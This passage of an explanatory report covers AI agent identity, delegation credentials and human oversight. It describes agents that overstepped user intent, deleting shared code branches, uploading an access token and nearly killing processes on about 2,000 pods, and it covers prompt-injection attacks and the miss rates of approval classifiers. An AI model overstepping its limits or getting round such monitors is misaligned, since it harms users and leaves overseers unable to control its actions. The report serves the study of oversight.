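| About 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $31 | $15 | $7.20 |
| None (Zhu, per completed task) | $31 | $31 | $31 |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so their figure applies to a company that keeps doing the same job and switches whenever a cheaper model is good enough. A company that always buys the newest reasoning model may see its cost per task stay level, as Zhu found. Benchmark questions are shorter than most agents' jobs, so the 13-fold figure is probably too optimistic for long jobs with many tool calls.

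Better models reduce the benefit of using a team on any particular job. If an agent gets each of the four parts right 99% of the time instead of 95%, it completes the job alone 96% of the time, and the same checker adds only two percentage points. Each additional success would then cost about $141 at today's prices. Cheap tokens therefore make teams affordable mainly for work that one agent still often gets wrong. As models improve, that work will increasingly be longer and harder jobs.

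## How agents are identified and authorised, and how widely this is done

As teams of agents become cheaper, one employee may have a dozen programs spending money or editing records in their name. Anyone who deals with those agents needs to know which one is acting and what it is authorised to do. Most of the technology for this exists and can work well inside a single company. It works much less well between companies, because few agents identify themselves to the websites they visit and no settled standard covers the whole chain from user to subagent to shop. Product launches and draft standards show what organisations can do, but are poor evidence of how many do it.

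### Four questions about an agent

An online shop that receives an order from an agent might ask which agent it is, who runs it, whom it acts for and what it may do. A full answer could be that it is one particular session of a shopping agent, run by a software company, acting for the manager of a small office and authorised to spend up to $300 on a chair.

The simplest way to give the agent access is to lend it the manager's account, but then none of the questions can be answered reliably. The shop sees only the manager's name, just as it would if a thief had the password. The agent can do anything the manager can, such as changing the delivery address. If several agents share a password or an API key (a code that works like a password for software), the log doesn't show which of them misbehaved, and revoking the shared password or key cuts them all off.

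Signed web requests and delegation credentials each answer more of the questions.

| Question | Borrowed user account | Shared password or key | Signed web request | Delegation credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Not shown | Any agent that has the key | Only if each agent has its own key | Yes |
| Who runs it? | Not shown | At best, the key's owner | Yes | Yes, if the credential includes it |
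| For whom does it act? | The account holder, or a thief | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| What may it do? | Anything the account holder may | Anything the key allows | Not shown | Yes, within stated limits |

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposed identifiers for agents in January 2024. Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed a version that identifies each "instance", roughly one user's session with one AI system. Part of the ID identifies the system and part identifies the session. Identifying the session matters because an attacker may have hijacked one session through prompt injection while thousands of others on the same model are working normally.

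An ID shared across services would also help stop a faulty agent. A shop can cancel the agent's API key, but that has no effect at other shops. If several services could report the same ID to the company running the agent, that company could find the session and shut it down.

The ID must also belong to the agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging one in a trusted company's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. An encrypted connection prevents the tampering, and a digital signature exposes the forgery. Catching a genuine ID on the wrong agent is harder, because the system has to tie the ID to the particular message the agent sent.

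### A purchase by a subagent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers all four questions. The system extends OAuth 2.0, which lets a calendar app read a user's airline bookings without the airline password, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the user is. The example of the office manager's chair shows how such a system could work when an agent starts a subagent.

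To authorise the purchase, the manager first logs in to an identity provider, a service that verifies who users are, and registers the agent there. The manager then writes the agent's permission, "one office chair, up to $300, from any of these three shops". A model converts this into rules that ordinary software can enforce, and the manager checks them because the wording doesn't specify whether the $300 includes delivery. South and colleagues recommend that limits apply mainly to the accounts, websites and data an agent can reach. Software can block a website without judging what the agent is trying to do there.

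The agent then receives a delegation token, a digital document that the manager signs. The delegation token refers to two other tokens, which identify the manager and the agent, and includes the limits and an expiry time, such as one hour later. The manager's card number stays with the payment service, so the agent can't leak it.

After comparing prices, the agent starts a subagent to buy the best chair. It gives the subagent a narrower credential, which works at one shop for ten minutes and allows spending of up to $250. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that use cryptography to stop any holder from passing on broader permissions than it has. But a model may still choose the limits, and it could pass on its full $300 limit when $250 would be enough.

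Narrow credentials don't stop a team of agents from overspending. If an agent with a total limit of $300 starts two subagents at different shops, each with a valid limit of $250, they could spend $500 between them, and neither shop would see anything wrong. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a shared record that reserves money against the total limit before issuing a single-use credential. Once the first subagent had reserved $250, the second could reserve no more than $50.

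When the order arrives, the shop checks the credential's signatures, expiry time and spending limit, and whether the manager has revoked it. It also needs proof that the subagent holds a secret key matching the credential, since otherwise anyone who copied the credential could use it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's authorisation in signed "mandates". A hash, a short code computed from the transaction details, ties each mandate to one purchase. If someone changes the chair or the price, the code no longer matches.

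A shop could still charge a card twice if two copies of the same valid mandate reach its servers at almost the same moment, because each server might find the mandate unused. *Provable Authority* cites an addition to AP2 by Lan and colleagues that makes each mandate work only once, even when requests arrive together.

Other payment protocols serve different purposes, so a shop could easily need more than one. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how an agent checks out, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify the agent.

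After the sale, the log should record the manager, the agent, the subagent, the credential, the item and the price. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each subagent's ID to the ID of the agent that started it. In their example, a user's agent starts many subagents to make scam phone calls, possibly through several AI companies. Investigators could follow the links from any one call back to the user. A careful criminal could avoid creating a link by copying text by hand between sessions, so a missing link wouldn't prove that two agents were unconnected.

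Revocation is the hardest step to get right. If the manager cancels a one-hour credential after ten minutes but the shop checks only the expiry time, the credential still works for another 50 minutes. Credentials that expire sooner reduce this risk, but an agent on an eight-hour job would need 48 ten-minute credentials in a row, and the job could stall at each renewal. The manager must also be able to cancel the credentials of subagents they have never heard of, which requires a record of every credential the agent passed on.

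Shared agents complicate revocation further. If two managers use the same price-checking agent and one withdraws permission, the agent should lose that manager's authority but keep the other's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that revokes individual links in the chain, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of permission remains.

If the shop also uses an agent, the buyer's agent has to check whom it is dealing with. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that sends a claim to an insurer's agent. Unless each agent checks the other's identity, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name.

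### Signed web requests

Many agents use a shop's ordinary website, which may be unable to accept a delegation token. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 standard, is a more modest solution that lets software sign the messages it sends to a website.

The company running the agent keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to sign chosen parts of each request, such as the website's name, the page and the time. The website uses the public key to check the signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, whereas anyone can copy the text a browser uses to identify itself.

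A signature protects only the parts of a request that the sender signs. If it covers the website's name and an expiry time, a thief can't reuse the request on another website or after it expires. If it leaves out the contents of the order, someone who intercepts the request could change them without invalidating the signature.

A valid signature shows who runs the agent, but not who sent it or what that person allowed. If a company uses one key for all its agents, the signature doesn't distinguish between them either. Still, signing is much simpler than full delegation, because the company can set it up without involving its users. At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index signed its requests.

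### Company registries and the agents they miss

A company can require every agent used inside it to have its own identity. Microsoft's Agent 365 has a registry that can include agents built with other companies' software. Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins and permissions, can give each agent a unique identity, an Entra Agent ID. Administrators can then limit the agent to the resources it needs and block it if an attacker seems to have taken it over.

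Being listed in the registry is separate from having an identity. Microsoft explains that Agent 365 also lists agents that have no Entra identity. Conversely, templates that a company created earlier for agent identities may not appear in the registry until someone registers them. Viewing the list requires no particular licence, but applying security controls to the agents does, so a company could list many agents and have little control over them.

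Microsoft's launch announcement names more than a dozen partners, including Adobe, SAP and Workday, but gives no number of customers or registered agents. Even a count of companies that "give agents identities" could mislead, because one company might give every agent its own credential while another might run 50 agents through a single account made for software. Both could truthfully answer yes in a survey, but only the first could tell from its log which agent deleted a file.

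An agent can be used at work without appearing in a registry. For example, an employee can install OpenClaw, a free scaffold, on a laptop and connect it to a work email account without the employer buying anything. If the agent uses the employee's own login, the mail server may record only the employee. The company could scan its own laptops for OpenClaw, but probably not the employee's home computer.

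At launch, Microsoft's registry covered agents with an Entra identity and those that a company chose to register. Microsoft promised that it would "soon" add "shadow agents", which staff run without approval. Administrators can quarantine an unapproved agent so that it can't connect to company resources, but they have to find it first. Blocking an agent that uses an employee's login may also block the employee. Staff would have less reason to give an agent their password if their company offered an easy way to get limited credentials.

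### NIST's work on standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined the project in February in a draft for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST would build examples in its laboratory from commercial products and publish a practical guide.

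The draft considers several standards that each cover part of the problem. OAuth handles permissions and is already the main way MCP authorises agents to use tools. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across systems, which could help a company withdraw an agent's access when the employee who set it up leaves.

Booth and colleagues also put many open questions to industry, including how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action, how to tie that action to a person's approval, and how to make the agent's log tamper-proof. They also ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. These questions closely match the weak points in the chair purchase, though asking them does not show that no answers exist.

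The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a 10 November conference talk by a co-author of the paper. Nine months after the draft, the description still called the project "planned". The responses show strong interest, but not how many respondents had already given their agents separate identities.

NIST's first project will leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would help a company control its own purchasing agent but not help a shop decide whether to accept an unknown agent as a customer.

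### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The best-known conflict over an outside agent concerns the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity on 31 October 2025 that it had repeatedly asked the company to identify Comet and that Perplexity had refused. Amazon sued a few days later. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Comet sent websites the same identifying text as Google's Chrome browser.

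The blog Educated Guesswork separates three issues in Amazon's complaint about Comet: it has security flaws that could harm its users, it keeps them from getting Amazon's personalised shopping experience, and it presents itself as Chrome. Identification would resolve only the last, because a browser that identifies itself correctly can be just as easy to trick.

On 9 March 2026, a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. Search Engine Land reports that Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet had entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". A delegation credential can prove what the user allows, but the website may have its own rules about what agents can do there.

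The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian anti-hacking laws because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

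The ruling applies only to two anti-hacking laws and the facts then before the court, and it doesn't decide whether an agent must identify itself. Cooley warns that agents whose developers' servers contact a website directly face greater legal risk. OpenAI's dots, which have their own computers in the cloud, could therefore be in a weaker legal position than Comet. The court also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users, so a customer who sends an agent may be the one who breaks those terms.

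Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against harm from agents (MLex, 2026). On 10 September, in the latest ruling, the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed.

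Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords held in secure storage but can't see them. Both companies could be right. Secure storage keeps a password from the model, but if Muse logs in as the customer, Amazon still isn't told that an agent is present. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, since people who sent it to the store saw a message that it was unauthorised.

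### Whether better identification is urgent

Identifying agents is arguably urgent because they already make purchases, send emails and run code. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues that when an agent causes harm, investigators need to establish which system did it and under whose authority. If the log recorded only the manager's name, nobody can add the subagent's identity afterwards. But the report judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether the proposed systems would work at scale.

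Sceptics can argue that companies already have the tools they need. South and colleagues write that authorising an agent need not be very different from authorising a calendar app. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that OAuth tokens and read-only API keys could already help trace an incident. In the scam-call example, Chan and colleagues concede that agent IDs might only save investigators time, because the police could trace internet addresses instead.

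This objection is largely right about work inside one company. Giving each agent its own short-lived account with few permissions would solve many of the problems without a new standard. Agents need tighter limits than most software because they may choose steps that nobody foresaw. The objection is weaker when the agent, its subagents and the shop belong to different organisations, because no single administrator can then see the whole chain or cancel it.

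Identification also threatens privacy. If an agent uses the same ID everywhere, companies could compare records and follow its user from site to site, much as they do with cookies. Chan and colleagues warn that advertisers could try to influence a particular person's agent, and that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an ID. Attackers could also use IDs to choose targets.

Better design can reduce these risks. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and personal use, and credentials that reveal only what a transaction requires. A shop could learn that the buyer is allowed to spend $300 without learning where they work. The shop could still pass on what it does learn, which is a good reason not to demand an ID for every visit to a web page. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, focused on uses such as large payments and contacting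 people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

The concern about large platforms is harder to answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, says big companies too often use anti-hacking law to bully newcomers (EFF). Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to respect a website's decision not to take part. People who run their own agents could also be locked out if shops accept only IDs from a few large developers. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. Such a service would make an ID easy to get, but it wouldn't oblige Amazon to accept it. Competition law or new rules on access would have to settle whether Amazon must.

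A valid identity also does not protect an agent from prompt injection. Suppose hidden text on a product page causes the subagent to buy a poor chair for $249. The purchase passes every check because the credential is genuine and the price is within the limit. Asking the manager to approve the final order might catch the mistake, but people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

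Limits still reduce the damage when an agent is fooled. If one purchase in 1,000 led to an attack that spent as much as it could, the average loss per purchase would be 30 cents with a $300 limit and $10 with a $10,000 card limit. Spending limits don't protect information, however. An agent with permission to read customer records and send emails could be tricked into emailing the records to a stranger. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. It could allow the agent to read the records or to email strangers, but not to do one after the other.

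## How people supervise agents, and whether supervision keeps up

A credential can stop an agent from overspending, but not from doing the wrong thing within its limits. People can deal with that in five ways: set limits beforehand, approve individual actions, monitor the run, stop it, and review and reverse the agent's work afterwards. Anyone who runs several agents all day can no longer approve every action, and software is taking over the approvals. In the published tests, the software does better than tired people but still lets some dangerous actions through.

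### The parts of oversight

Limits set beforehand are the part of supervision that takes the least effort to operate. A company can run its bug-fixing agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes how a sandbox determines where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which files stay protected. A sandbox works at any hour and doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad action. But it stops only what somebody foresaw, and it makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent without network access can't download a package it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

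Approving actions one at a time lets people catch mistakes that depend on context, such as deleting a folder that a colleague still uses, before they cause harm. But the agent has to wait for each approval, and Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users think constant waiting defeats the purpose of automation.

Monitoring lets an agent keep working while a person or program watches. It can reveal a pattern that no single action shows, such as an agent trying one password after another. However, a quick action may finish before an alert goes out, and someone has to respond to the alerts.

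Stopping an agent limits how far a problem spreads, but it can leave work half done, such as a transfer of records between two databases. If a stop halts the orchestrator but not its subagents, the subagents keep running. Some products stop agents automatically. Claude Code hands control back to the user after its automatic checker refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's Codex has a threshold of three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These rules catch an agent that keeps attempting actions the checker refuses, but they don't catch a single harmful action that the checker allows.

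The other parts of supervision are less necessary when people can undo what an agent does. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, because programmers keep a history of every version and can restore an earlier one. But nobody can take back a sent email or a password revealed to a stranger. Reviewing a mistake afterwards comes too late to prevent it but can prevent the next one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company investigates and discloses unwanted behaviour by its models, and came with six reports from the previous six months.

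### Twenty hours of review in a day

The heaviest Codex users get more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. If each agent takes one action every 30 seconds, 60 hours of work contains 7,200 actions. A person who needs ten seconds to read and judge each action would take 20 hours to review them all.

Both assumptions probably understate the time review would take. Claude Code averages about ten actions per prompt and its median turn lasts 45 seconds, which suggests a faster pace than one action every 30 seconds. At one action every ten seconds, the review would take 60 hours. Ten seconds is also very little time for a reviewer to understand an unfamiliar command.

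People stop paying close attention to agents' requests well before they run out of time to review them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

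The testers weren't working on their own projects, and programmers probably guard their own files more carefully. People who click without reading also reach 50 requests sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Still, the 5% figure would need a very large correction to be reassuring.

People seem to supervise better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that they read the plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous one, because many of those who reject a plan may just prefer another approach.

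### Automatic approval by a second model

Developers' main solution is to have another model approve the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files, searching and editing within the project need no approval. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

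The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and hidden instructions on a web page never reach it directly. The drawback is that if the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

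Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. The main agent works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent judges its requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI explains that the main agent is built to finish the task and so may treat an approval step as an obstacle.

A classifier can also choose which actions a person should see, and this changes the calculation above. The table assumes that one action in 100, or 72 of the 7,200, is risky enough to need a person, and applies the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026. The quick filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the reasoning step added, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

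| What a person reviews | Actions a day | Time at 10 seconds each | Time at 2 minutes each | Risky actions the person never sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 7,200 | 20 hours | 240 hours | 0 |
| Choices of a perfect classifier | 72 | 12 minutes | 2.4 hours | 0 |
| Choices of the quick filter | 673 | 1.9 hours | 22 hours | 5 |
| Choices of both stages | 88 | 15 minutes | 2.9 hours | 12 |

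With both stages, one person could spend two minutes on each flagged action and finish in a morning, but 12 risky actions a day would go ahead without review. The zero in the top row is also misleading, because a reviewer who catches 5% of risky actions would approve 68 of the 72.

The result depends heavily on how common risky actions are. If only one action in 1,000 is risky, the two stages miss about one risky action a day, but false alarms outnumber real ones by almost five to one. A reviewer who finds that most alarms are false may go back to clicking "approve". Claude Code mostly avoids this problem by not asking a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

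The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for example, has not authorised the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

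Auto mode did much better than people in the August experiment, blocking 89% of the planted commands. People refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Results from ordinary use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

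Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and none of 720 attacks on three Claude models succeeded. The attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind. Auto mode may also have contributed little, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack from a package with instructions to download a second, malicious package before running the tests, because the download looks like part of the job.

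Teams of agents are harder to supervise because a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would be, so everything in the instruction looks authorised to a classifier watching the subagent. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction when the orchestrator sends it. It also checks the subagent's whole history of actions before the results go back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. This second check only adds a warning, which the orchestrator may ignore.

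### Greenlight

Greenlight, which AWS announced on 1 December 2026, relies on fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. It checks the rules with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to determine whether a statement follows from given rules and facts.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a company sets and enforces limits on an agent. The agent starts with no access to any tool or network address, and the company's team chooses which to allow. A language model drafts rules from material such as the company's procedures, security standards and past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for rules that conflict and for ways to reach anything outside the approved access. The team sees which past calls the new rules would have blocked, and approves or changes the rules. Software outside the agent then checks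 every tool call, so the agent can't alter the rules or get around them.

AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced a tool for enforcing rules from outside a year before Greenlight. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says Greenlight's advance is checking the rules before they take effect. Greenlight searches possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and it finds permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email.

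Suppose a shop's rule is that no agent may refund more than $500 without a manager's approval. Testing shows that the agent obeyed in the cases tried, while a proof covers every case the rule describes, provided the agent's tools report accurately. If the software that confirms the manager's identity wrongly reports success, the refund goes through even though the proof is still valid. The proof also can't show that $500 was a sensible limit. Some policies can't be translated into rules at all. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, gives the example of an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

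AWS's examples overstate what Greenlight can do. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success. The exact figure is 37%, if one error ruins the job. But Greenlight blocks forbidden actions, and many errors are permitted actions that happen to be wrong. In an example from *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), an airline rebooks 100,000 passengers a day, and Greenlight proved a rule that none may be left stranded. A rule could usefully prevent the agent from cancelling a seat before it has confirmed another, but not from putting someone on a needlessly late flight.

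Greenlight is still in preview, doesn't yet support multi-agent systems, and has no published results from regular use. It shifts people's work more than it removes it. Someone who no longer reviews 7,200 actions must instead get the security, legal and finance departments to agree on precise rules, and then keep those rules up to date.

### Monitoring by the provider

The company that supplies a model can watch for problems that its users miss or cause. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors agents that its own staff use. Probes first read a model's internal activity, then a model reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally a person responds. Checks that need little compute can cover a great deal of activity, so people need to see only what is left. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's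 Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a test METR published in October, found gaps in this monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended its coverage.

Providers find it harder to supervise customers' agents because they see little of what happens in the customers' systems. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider monitors it.

### Three incidents

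Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are copies of a project's code on a shared server. An example that Anthropic adapted from the log shows how this can happen. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning those on their own computer, and the agent lists the shared ones, picks those that match a pattern and deletes them. There was no effective check before a destructive action, or limit that kept the agent away from shared branches. The problem was that a single agent had too much freedom, not that there were too many agents.

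In the other case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. This was hard to undo. A team can restore a deleted branch if someone still has a copy, but deleting an uploaded token doesn't rule out that someone has already copied it, so the safe course is to revoke it and issue another. The missing safeguard was a limit on what the agent could read and send. A token that expired within minutes would also have made the mistake much less serious. As in the first case, a single agent could have caused this.

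Anthropic attributes both cases to a model taking more initiative than its user intended. The company also reports a near miss during a long session, when Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

The third incident was deliberate misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was testing a company's defences.

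Requiring human approval could not have helped, because the attackers were the ones approving the agents' actions. Only Anthropic, as the provider, was in a position to notice the campaign, and its monitoring detected it after some of the break-ins had already happened. Both the number of agents and their freedom to act made the attack worse. By running groups of Claude Code sessions together, a few people could attack many targets faster than they could have by hand.

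### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the right training and authority. Under the Act, oversight should suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, and people don't have to approve every action.

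"High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify and one that fixes ordinary software bugs would not. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. No company had to comply yet as of December 2026.

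Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can access, to define when a person must give approval, such as before an irreversible action, and to keep checking whether human oversight works.

That last piece of advice is the most useful of these requirements, given how the testers behaved. A company could have a person review every action, record every click and still catch only one dangerous command in 20. It would discover this only by planting dangerous commands to test its reviewers.

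### Whether growth outruns oversight

There is good evidence that people are giving up on approving each action. Experienced users of Claude Code turned on full auto-approval about twice as often as new users. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Some of these people may work in sandboxes, where skipping approval does little harm. But in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or people run several at once.

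Most use is far more limited. Typical turns are short, most Codex users outside OpenAI run one agent at a time, and most of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey could take at most ten steps before a user had to step in. VentureBeat's surveys also suggest that more companies now expect to keep human approval, though the surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day, each taking ten actions, could review all 200 actions in 33 minutes, at ten seconds per action. Ordinary users therefore still have time to supervise their agents, but they may not have the attention, because if every action needed approval, they would get their fiftieth approval prompt during the fifth task.

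Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action. This is sensible, but it works only if somebody notices the problem in time. A person supervising five agents, each acting every 30 seconds, would have a new action to review every six seconds. In practice, that person can intervene only when a classifier flags a problem, so the quality of human oversight depends on the quality of the classifier.

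Agent use has therefore outgrown step-by-step human approval, at least for heavy users, but not oversight in general. Classifiers can keep up with the volume, but their mistakes grow with it. If the user in the table ran ten times as many agents, the 12 missed actions would become 120 a day, and keeping the number at 12 would require cutting the miss rate from 17% to 1.7%. Improvement on that scale is possible but hasn't happened yet. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot, and the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

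Limiting what agents can do and reversing what they have done work better as the number of agents and actions grows, because a sandbox blocks the ten-thousandth attempt as easily as the first, and a backup restores a file whichever agent deleted it. Willison drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's results, and is looking for ways to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm. Such agents would need much less supervision, but could do less of the work people want them for.
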